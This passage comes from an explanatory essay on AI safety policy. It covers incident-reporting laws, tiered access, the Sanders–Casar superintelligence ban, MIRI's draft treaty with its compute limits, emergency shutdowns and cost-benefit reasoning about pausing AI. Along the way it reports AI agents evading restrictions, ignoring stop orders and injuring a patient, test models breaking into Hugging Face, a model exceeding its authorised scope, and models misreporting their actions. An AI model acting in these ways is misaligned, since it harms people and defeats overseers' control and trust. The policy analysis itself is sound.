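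Some months later, a hospital in Illinois is using the model as an agent to manage its computer systems. The agent gets around its restrictions, ignores commands to stop and switches off equipment, and a patient is injured. This is a loss of control that causes bodily injury, so the developer must report it to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the agent still threatens lives, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

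The Illinois Act does not require the company to tell its users about the incident. Someone in Chicago could keep using the same model without hearing about the hospital, unless the company, an official or a journalist made the incident public. Members of the public could report it to the state themselves, but only if they knew about it. The Act also gives officials no power to take the model off the market.

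If the same thing happened in a hospital in Lyon, the company would have to report it to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. EU law doesn't guarantee that users would hear about it directly either. But the Commission could order the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and users would notice when features or the whole service disappeared. Under the Accord, the company would have to fix the fault and inform its board committee, but it could keep the matter private.

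The injured patient in Illinois could not sue under the new Act, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The patient could still bring an ordinary injury claim under other laws. The attorney general could fine the company if it reported late or broke its own safety plan, but the injury alone would not be a violation. In the EU, anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority. The Accord has no complaints procedure.

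### Tiered access

A company can also release a model in more than one version. The public gets a version that refuses certain requests, while vetted users get fewer refusals or a more capable model. Anthropic did this with Mythos, which it limited to trusted partners such as big technology companies and banks. It added another 150 organisations in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A bank can use such a model to find weaknesses in its own systems and repair them before criminals find them.

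For most people, tiered access would mean an occasional refusal from the model. It would be more of a nuisance for a student of computer security, or for the owner of a small online shop who wants to test its defences, because the model may be unable to tell them from an attacker. They could apply for the version restricted to vetted users, but the company would need to know who they are. It might ask for a passport, proof of employment and an explanation of what they want to do, and then keep a record of what they ask the model.

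Those identity checks would have drawbacks. Stored identity documents attract thieves, and people may avoid asking sensitive but legitimate questions if their names are attached. Large institutions would also pass more easily than freelancers or people without the right papers. A company could reduce these problems by checking only people who want the restricted version, so everyone else could use the ordinary one without proving who they are. The Illinois Act requires no identity checks, but the report on each new model must list any general restrictions on its use.

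Tiered access mainly protects against misuse. It does much less to prevent loss of control, since a well-meaning bank can lose control of an agent too. OpenAI's researchers were about as trusted as users can be, and the models they were testing still broke into Hugging Face.

### Are these rules too weak?

Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has good reason to find these measures inadequate. A company could publish a report describing a grave risk and release the model the same day without breaking Illinois law, if its own safety plan allowed it. The largest fine under the Act's main penalty section, $3 million, is 0.6% of yearly revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the market leaders. Incident reports arrive after the harm, so they don't help if the first serious failure is irreversible. An official analysis for the California Assembly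 described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed.

The best reply is that governments can't run a stricter system until they know more and have people to run it. A licensing office would need inspectors, reliable tests and a record of what tends to go wrong. New York's law sets up a state office that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fisher Phillips explains that developers will fund the office through fees and that it will publish yearly reports on AI safety risks. California will bring together safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to work on audit standards. In Illinois, officials must include any changes they recommend to the law in their yearly summary for lawmakers.

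This reply is convincing about staff and auditors, who take years to train under any policy, but less so about evidence. The first Illinois summary is not due until January 2029, which may be too late if Paul Christiano is right that people could lose control of AI in the very near term. Officials would also learn little about the failures that matter most from a record that leaves out most near misses. Lawmakers could fix that without slowing development by requiring a report whenever a model escapes a test environment or enters someone else's systems without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

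The state laws may also not last in their present form. Skadden notes that Illinois passed its Act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. If Congress replaced the state laws with only the Accord's four layers, Americans would lose the public safety plans, incident reports and published audits.

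## What would change if advanced AI were paused or banned?

Most people would probably keep the chatbots they have, but better ones would stop arriving. People who train AI models, own many powerful chips or do AI research would face bigger changes. How much bigger would depend on the policy's exact wording. Two proposals, a bill in the US Congress and a draft international agreement, are not in force but are detailed enough to go through provision by provision.

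### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the introduction of their bill on 23 September 2026, in a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill still had no number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MeriTalk dates the introduction to 3 September, but on that day Sanders's office called the bill "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out.

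Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari was still urging Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, so no such law existed by then.

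The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from 3 September by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, used a broader definition that included systems that "match" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's chatbots arguably meet that earlier definition, so a court might have read it as banning products people use every day. The newer wording makes this less likely, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a domain and how many make "most".

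The pause has a clearer boundary, as it would cover systems that took 10^25 or more operations to train, which is also the threshold for the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. That could take a long time. California gave itself until 2028 just to set its criteria for AI assessors, and it didn't have to create a cabinet department first. The president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or help end it sooner by filling them quickly.

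After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that the company would also have to submit its plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Officials would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown commands.

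Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This provision could affect daily life more than the ban on superintelligence itself, because some existing models have already given false accounts of their actions in laboratory tests. If the department took the provision literally, it might order a company to retrain or withdraw a chatbot that millions of people use. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for, which would be much milder than a ban. Citizens who want to know whether the bill would take away a product they use should ask the sponsors about this provision first.

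Anyone who breaks or tries to get around the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Its customers would presumably lose their service. People who only chat with a model would not be breaking a ban on developing and deploying, but a small business that builds a product on someone else's model would want to know whether that counts as deploying it.

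Sanders had taken a different approach in March, when he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reports that it would also stop upgrades. The later law would have to prevent any increase in household utility bills and let local communities approve or reject projects, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*. People who live near a proposed site would notice the moratorium most. The bill is a weak tool against extinction risk because companies could still train more capable models in the data centres they already have. It went to a Senate committee the day Sanders introduced it, and Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*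 listed no further action as of June.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, wants to stop progress towards superintelligence worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a deal led by the United States and China that could last for decades. It might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that their methods worked, and governments had strong controls on misuse. Those conditions are so demanding that the agreement is closer to a ban than a pause.

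The core of the agreement is a set of limits on training, which MIRI's *Summary* lists:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations for post-training, which means further training of a model that already exists.
- Any training above 10^22 operations needs approval and monitoring.

By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, starting with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The prohibition begins at less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4. No newcomer could legally train a rival to today's leading chatbots with today's methods, so the companies that already own one would face much less competition in the future.

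Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could go ahead with permission. The trainer would have to hand over the code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. So a university in Ohio would need a Chinese official's approval to train a medium-sized model. The inspectors' agency could pause the run if it found something alarming, and could grant exceptions for narrow purposes such as medicine.

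The agreement would also require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips made for AI, to move their chips to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives governments 120 days to find, register and move all clusters this large. It counts every supercomputer as one of these clusters, including those used for weather forecasts, although inspectors could be less strict with computers that are unlikely to run AI.

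Better algorithms could eventually make it possible to train a dangerous model with little computing power, so MIRI would restrict research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and ways to train one model across many locations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. They would face the harshest change, since the agreement could end their line of work and let officials interview them and track their employment.

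MIRI does not expect governments to sign this text soon. It suggests that the United States and China start by tracking their own chips and promising not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Most people would notice no change during the early stages.

### How long one gaming card would take

Whether the limits would catch ordinary computer owners is a matter of arithmetic:

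time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves. Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate training costs, and we use the same figure here. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second. MIRI puts that at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so a gaming card performs about 100 to 330 trillion.

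At half its top speed, a fast card performs 165 trillion operations per second and would take about 192 years to perform 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s perform about 7,900 trillion per second and would take four years.

| Operations | What starts there | One gaming card (fast to slow) | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's approval and monitoring | 1.9 to 6.4 years | 15 days |
| 10^23 | MIRI's ban on post-training | 19 to 64 years | 5 months |
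| 10^24 | MIRI's ban on all training | 190 to 640 years | 4 years |
| 10^25 | The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill | 1,900 to 6,400 years | 40 years |

Someone with a gaming computer could therefore keep playing, run downloaded models and train small ones without coming near a limit. Roughly 48 to 160 gaming cards would equal 16 H100s. An esports arena might have that many in one room, and a literal reading of the early treaty draft could cover them, because the draft counts graphics chips in one location as a cluster. The research limits might affect gamers more. If graphics cards count as AI chips, a ban on designing faster AI chips could prevent the next generation of cards. The draft also lists the small AI processors in many new phones, but leaves the definition to an annex that nobody has written.

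Universities are closer to the limit, since a well-funded laboratory owns about sixteen H100s. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would exceed it. If several research groups had each bought their own machines, the building as a whole could need to be registered, and the researchers would have to use their chips remotely in a monitored facility. Even a laboratory under the limit would need approval for any project that used its whole cluster for more than 15 days. In the early draft, the agency has 30 days to object and can extend that period, so researchers could wait longer for approval than the training would take.

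Small firms that use a chatbot over the internet would face no new paperwork. A firm that adapts an existing model to its own documents would usually not need approval either. Running one fast gaming graphics card for a weekend, for example, would use about 3 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/350 of the amount that requires approval.

The table also shows a weakness in MIRI's plan. A cluster just small enough to avoid registration could break the post-training ban in five months without inspection. If ten such clusters could work together, they would reach the 10^24 limit in the same time. MIRI would restrict research into distributed training to keep that difficult. Its agency could also lower the thresholds as methods improve, so a hobbyist or laboratory within the rules one year might not be the next.

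### What would go on, and what would stop

Scher and colleagues want people to keep access to current AI applications. Under their agreement, someone could still ask a chatbot to translate a letter or explain a tax form, but the chatbot would run on monitored chips. The early draft lets inspectors limit the speed of chips, or of the connections between them, to make sure nobody is secretly training a model. It also requires owners to switch off chips that inspectors cannot check. Chatbots could become slower, and some might be unavailable for a while as companies moved their machines.

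Sanders and Casar describe a pause on development, so existing chatbots would presumably stay available during it. After the pause, companies would need a charter to keep selling them. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. MIRI's proposal would also allow narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, industrial automation and self-driving cars.

New general-purpose models built with more computing power would stop appearing. OpenAI provided a small example of this in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Customers kept the existing models and lost only an improvement they had never used. They also didn't wait long for a newer model, as OpenAI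 had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by 19 November, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*.

A legal pause could last for years, and customers could not switch to a competitor the way they could in November, when Anthropic and Google also had new models on offer. Companies might welcome that restriction, because a developer that holds back a risky model today can lose customers to one that doesn't.

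The effect on updates is harder to predict. A chatbot whose training had stopped would gradually fall out of date, and its makers would still find faults to fix. The early treaty draft counts any further training of an old model as post-training, so a company could use up to 10^23 operations for it, but would need approval above 10^22. The company could also rewrite the model's instructions, since this would not change its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sanders and Casar are less clear about updates. If retraining an existing model counts as development, a strict pause could delay fixing a dangerous fault, unless officials treated the fix as removing a dangerous capability.

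Neither proposal deals well with open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run them. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* describes such models as already widely distributed and largely uncontrolled. A government could stop a company from publishing the next one, but it could not recall the copies people have already downloaded. They could keep using those copies during a pause, and could train them further at home, where a breach would be hard to detect. This is reassuring for people who only want to use the models, but it also means a pause would not remove any dangerous abilities already in circulation.

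The rules on publication would affect students, teachers and people who write about AI for a hobby. MIRI's early draft forbids teaching or publishing banned research as well as doing it. Lessons on how current models work would probably be legal, because the restriction applies to improvements. Officials would decide which improvements are banned and which only need supervision, and a lecturer could hardly predict their decisions. In the United States, such a rule might also violate the constitutional protection of free speech. A similar question went to court in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't include any limit on publishing.

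### Switching off a data centre

Unlike a pause, which prevents new models, an emergency shutdown would turn off models people already use. The FRONTIER Act, a bill Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would give the US government a new power to order such a shutdown, according to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

The effect on the public would depend on what officials switched off. If they stopped only a training run, nobody outside the company would notice at first. If they stopped a model that was in use, every chatbot that relied on it would stop working, and agents would stop mid-task. A student could wait until the next day, but a clinic that lets an agent book its appointments would need staff who can do it by hand. Someone would also have to check which half-finished orders and payments had gone through. Shops and schools that use a different company's model would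 carry on as normal.

Cutting the power to a whole data centre would do more damage, because the same building may also run websites, email or payment systems unrelated to AI. The early MIRI draft proposes that governments keep AI chips apart from most other computers. If governments did that before an emergency, officials could turn off the AI and leave the rest running.

A shutdown also works only if someone knows it is needed and which machines to turn off. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) recount in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that OpenAI's staff did not know this during the Hugging Face breach, even though the agents took over the computers that ran their own test. Closing OpenAI's data centre would have left Hugging Face's computers running. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds.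 He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments can stop when it matters most.

### Would other countries carry on?

Many opponents of a pause think it would simply let someone else build the dangerous system. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) claims that a moratorium like the one Sanders proposed in March would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

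MIRI accepts much of this objection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These estimates date from 2025, so the gaps may have changed, but the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill could easily outlast six months because it continues until a new department is operating.

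The sponsors propose diplomacy, and their bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using export controls. Sanders points out that Ronald Reagan, a fierce anti-communist, negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But the American pause would begin immediately, while talks with China could take years.

What a country would lose by pausing alone depends on what the winner of the AI race would gain. If the winner would gain a powerful tool, the country that pauses gives up something valuable. If nobody can control superintelligence, as MIRI believes, winning only determines where the disaster starts. Even then, one country's pause would delay the disaster by months at most unless other countries also stopped.

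MIRI proposes that a coalition of countries control the supply of AI chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory onwards and refused to sell to countries outside the agreement, those countries would have to rely on the chips they already owned or build their own chip industry. Sanctions would put further pressure on them. As a last resort, MIRI's proposed agreement allows cyberattacks or military strikes on a facility being used to try to build superintelligence, so people asked to support the agreement should know that it carries some risk of war.

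This largely answers the worry about small countries, which could not easily get thousands of chips in secret, but it does little to address the worry about China, because the plan can't work until China joins. The Netherlands and Taiwan would also have to cooperate, although MIRI's plan would initially give seats on the governing council only to the United States and China. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. A government that sees AI as a race is unlikely to let its rival's inspectors into its data centres.

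The coalition's control over chips would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues admit that better training methods and more widely distributed hardware would make their agreement less effective, and that both become more likely the longer governments wait. Members could also leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. A departing member would have to cooperate while the others made sure it kept no means of building superintelligence, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to give up its best computers.

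## What would these policies cost, and how can the cost be weighed against the risk?

Safety plans, incident reports and audits place little burden on the public, because they let AI development continue. A pause or a ban could be a large burden, mostly because it would delay or prevent medical and economic progress. Economists have a standard way to weigh such losses against a risk of death. The result often depends less on money than on how many lives better AI would save.

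### Who would pay

Sick and elderly people have the most to lose from a delay. If a pause on more capable models delays the discovery of a cancer treatment from 2032 to 2035, some patients whom the treatment would have saved will die, though nobody can say how many. MIRI's agreement would reduce the loss by allowing narrow medical AI. Even without a pause, new treatments would take time to go through clinical trials and reach patients around the world. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom mostly favours speed, but even he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates.

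Everyone else would lose some income. Americans' average income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI raising that to 10%, a very high figure chosen to give AI the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, a one-year delay would leave incomes about 7% lower than without the delay, and the gap would persist. If AI added only half a percentage point to growth, the gap would be about 0.5%. The loss would hurt poor people most, since an extra dollar matters more to them.

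Savers could take a more sudden loss, because many pension funds hold shares in AI companies and chipmakers. Suppose a tenth of someone's $100,000 pension is in companies whose share price depends on AI models continuing to improve, and a ban halves that price. The pension falls by $5,000. A 30-year-old has decades to make up the loss, but someone about to retire doesn't. Companies that already sell popular chatbots might lose less than others, since a pause would protect them from new competitors.

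People who sell and maintain existing models could keep working during a pause. Researchers who train new models would need other work, and data centre builders might too. But a pause would also delay any job losses from automation, which would give office workers who fear replacement more time.

Some of the harms from these policies would not be financial. To enforce MIRI's limits, governments would have to know who owns powerful chips and what those chips are computing. Licensing would let a regulator decide which companies may compete, and a start-up would struggle to pay for tests that a large company can easily afford. If only two or three companies held licences, their customers could face higher prices, and everyone would depend more on how those companies behaved. Bostrom lists a recession and a drift towards totalitarian control among the possible harms of a pause, but doesn't quantify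 either.

### The break-even sum

Governments already weigh money against deaths when they decide whether to require safer roads or cleaner air. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), American agencies commonly value a life at $10 million or more. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay to avoid small risks, not the price at which anyone would agree to die. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life.

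If a policy costs C dollars per person in total, and a life is worth V dollars, the policy's benefit exceeds its cost when it lowers each person's risk of death by more than C ÷ V. With V at $10 million, a policy that costs $1,000 per person has to lower that risk by more than 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points.

The test gets harder to pass if the delay itself costs lives, because the policy must also make up for those deaths:

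break-even reduction = C ÷ V + (years of delay × yearly risk of death that AI would have removed)

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones imagines an AI so good for medicine that the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. Each year without it, everyone's chance of dying would be 0.5 percentage points higher than with it. The table compares that with a much smaller benefit, a fall from 1% to 0.99%. Its results are in percentage points.

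| Cost per person | Delay costs no lives | One-year delay, small medical benefit | One-year delay, death rate would have halved | Five-year delay, death rate would have halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.501 | 2.501 |
| $1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 2.51 |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| $100,000 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If delaying AI causes no deaths, whether the policy is worthwhile depends entirely on its price. If AI would have halved the death rate, it hardly matters whether the policy costs $100 or $10,000. The argument against a pause based on its price is therefore very different from the one based on lost cures, which is much stronger if AI would really produce those cures.

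The table shows how much a policy must reduce the risk, not how large the risk is. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a pause would remove a tenth of it, or 1 percentage point. A one-year pause that costs $10,000 per person is then worthwhile, even if AI would have halved the death rate. A five-year pause is not, unless the extra years lower the risk by at least another 1.6 percentage points. If a rival country builds the same system on the same date, a pause doesn't reduce the risk at all, so no pause is worthwhile.

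The calculation depends on the value placed on a life. A value of $10 million per life suits the United States, but if a poorer country used $1 million, a $1,000 policy would have to lower the risk ten times as much to justify its cost. The calculation also counts every death equally, although delaying medical progress would mostly kill old people and extinction would kill children too.

### How much to spend on safety

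Jones uses the same reasoning to ask what a country should spend on making AI safer. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year, if the spending removed the risk. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

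Spending might not reduce the risk much, so Jones's model makes cautious assumptions about its effect. In the main example, the chance of extinction over the next ten years is 1%, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of that. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The example also gives no weight to future generations. Even so, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, typically because the risk was tiny or the money achieved little.

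These recommendations, from a March 2025 version of the paper, look too high. By the paper's figures, removing all the avoidable risk in the main example is worth about 60% of one year's GDP, yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158%. The formula appears to count ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year in the cost. If it counted ten years in both, the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

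That weakens the claim that even a 1% risk justifies enormous spending, but it doesn't refute the broader argument, because many AI researchers put the risk well above 1%. At a 5% risk, with the other assumptions unchanged, the corrected formula gives a recommended spending level of about 8% of GDP a year.

Jones also assumes that companies will go on to build advanced AI, so his model more directly supports paying for safety research than pausing development.

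### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones starts from the benefits instead, asking what one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth accepting in return for 10% growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who already have plenty. In slides from November, Jones (2025) points out that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people do need more years to enjoy what they have.

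The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

| How much a doubling of income is worth | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as much as the previous doubling | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as the previous doubling | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the previous doubling | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

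In one model, even unlimited wealth isn't worth a 3% chance of extinction if extra money quickly loses value as people get richer. Extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, so the result changes dramatically if AI lengthens lives. The model treats death from cancer and death from AI alike, counting only the total risk. If AI doubled life expectancy from 100 years to 200, a one-in-four chance of immediate death would start to look acceptable.

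Jones names two important limits of his model. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. It also compares using AI now with never using it, so it can't be used to decide whether to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses. After a correction to the code in August 2025, a pause was the best option in the extended model under some assumptions.

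### The case for moving quickly

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, he points out, and everyone alive today will eventually join them if nothing changes. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises average life expectancy when:

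(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%, but the result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting makes sense in Bostrom's model when researchers can use the time to lower the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and more than nine years for a starting risk of 50%. Both delays get longer if people value distant years less than near ones. At a starting risk of 5%, the best choice in the model is to go ahead at once.

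Bostrom would prefer to reach the necessary abilities quickly and then pause briefly before full release, so that researchers could study the real system instead of guessing about it. His work therefore counts against a treaty that might last for decades, but not against every pause. The Hugging Face breach is a problem for his plan, because OpenAI's models did their damage while the company was still testing them.

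Faster AI development would also help some people more than others. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait than young, healthy people in rich countries, so Bostrom thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should favor even faster development.

A badly designed pause could even raise the risk. If chips and algorithms kept improving while the largest training runs were paused, AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. An exemption for national security could push the work into military laboratories, where outsiders would see less of it.

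### Consent, future people and irreversible mistakes

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds this reasoning reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that people have preferences his calculation leaves out, and said the view he had analysed might be only one component of a more plausible one.

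Bostrom's formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 people in every 100, and Jones admits that his own model does too. But very few of us would agree to kill 97 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive today. Including later generations makes the loss from a delay look much smaller. If humanity could last another 10,000 years, a ten-year delay would use up a thousandth of that time, so the delay would benefit future people if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found even very long delays could be worthwhile from this point of view.

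Jones found an exception in which AI halves the death rate. Giving more weight to the future can then raise the acceptable risk of extinction above 90%, because later generations would live longer too. But this again compares building AI now with never building it. If waiting makes AI safer, future people could have the longer lives without taking that risk.

People can favour caution without caring about future generations, because the break-even calculation counts only those alive today. Whether or not future people are counted, it matters that extinction is irreversible, while a country can end a pause that has gone on too long. But people who die waiting for a cure can't be brought back either, and Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could quietly become permanent. That is a good reason to write clear conditions for ending a pause into the law.

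### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think calculations like these are a poor basis for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they object that every estimate of AI risk is a personal judgement, and they see no reliable way to measure the benefits people lose when a policy restricts AI. The break-even calculation avoids part of this problem because it shows how large a reduction in risk someone would have to believe in to justify the policy. It still requires an estimate of the cost, which for a long pause is largely guesswork.

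Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning the true risk may turn out to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that, in early 2025, seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. They expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off long before they let it run a factory. They think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

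Some people would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Hospitals, schools and power companies would get help finding and fixing weaknesses in their computers. Companies that make DNA to order would screen requests more carefully, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon with or without AI. Governments would fund early warning systems and protect whistleblowers. Most of this would be useful even if extinction risk turned out to be zero.

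Restrictions, on the other hand, tend to spread. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent for AI and estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. A government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore have to keep adding controls, including on what researchers may publish. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

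MIRI would argue that controlling advanced chips can limit AI much as controlling uranium limits nuclear weapons, though it accepts that control over chips would weaken with time. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a country that relied only on restriction would be very vulnerable if a breakthrough suddenly made powerful models cheap to train.

The July breach, which happened after both essays appeared, weakens one part of their case, because gradual adoption offers little protection against a system that can affect organizations that haven't adopted it. But Hugging Face recovered, as supporters of resilience would hope. Recovery requires survivors, so resilience is most convincing for disasters that leave most of society intact. It can prevent extinction only by stopping a smaller disaster from growing.

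Some critics of the view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs still oppose slowing its development. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls that view deeply wrong, but opposes slowing down because America's adversaries would not do the same.

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to challenge the idea that rivals must keep racing. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both governments think a loss of control would be bad enough, each prefers to pause out of self-interest. If they are somewhat less worried, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. If they fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, they race, especially when the race is close. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently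 seems limited. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

A government can pay for most resilience measures whether or not it also wants a pause. The main conflict is over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor want them widely available so that defenders can use them and a few companies don't hold all the power, though they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government that expects superintelligence soon would want to stop anyone from publishing the next open-weight model.

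## What do people need to know in order to judge such a policy?

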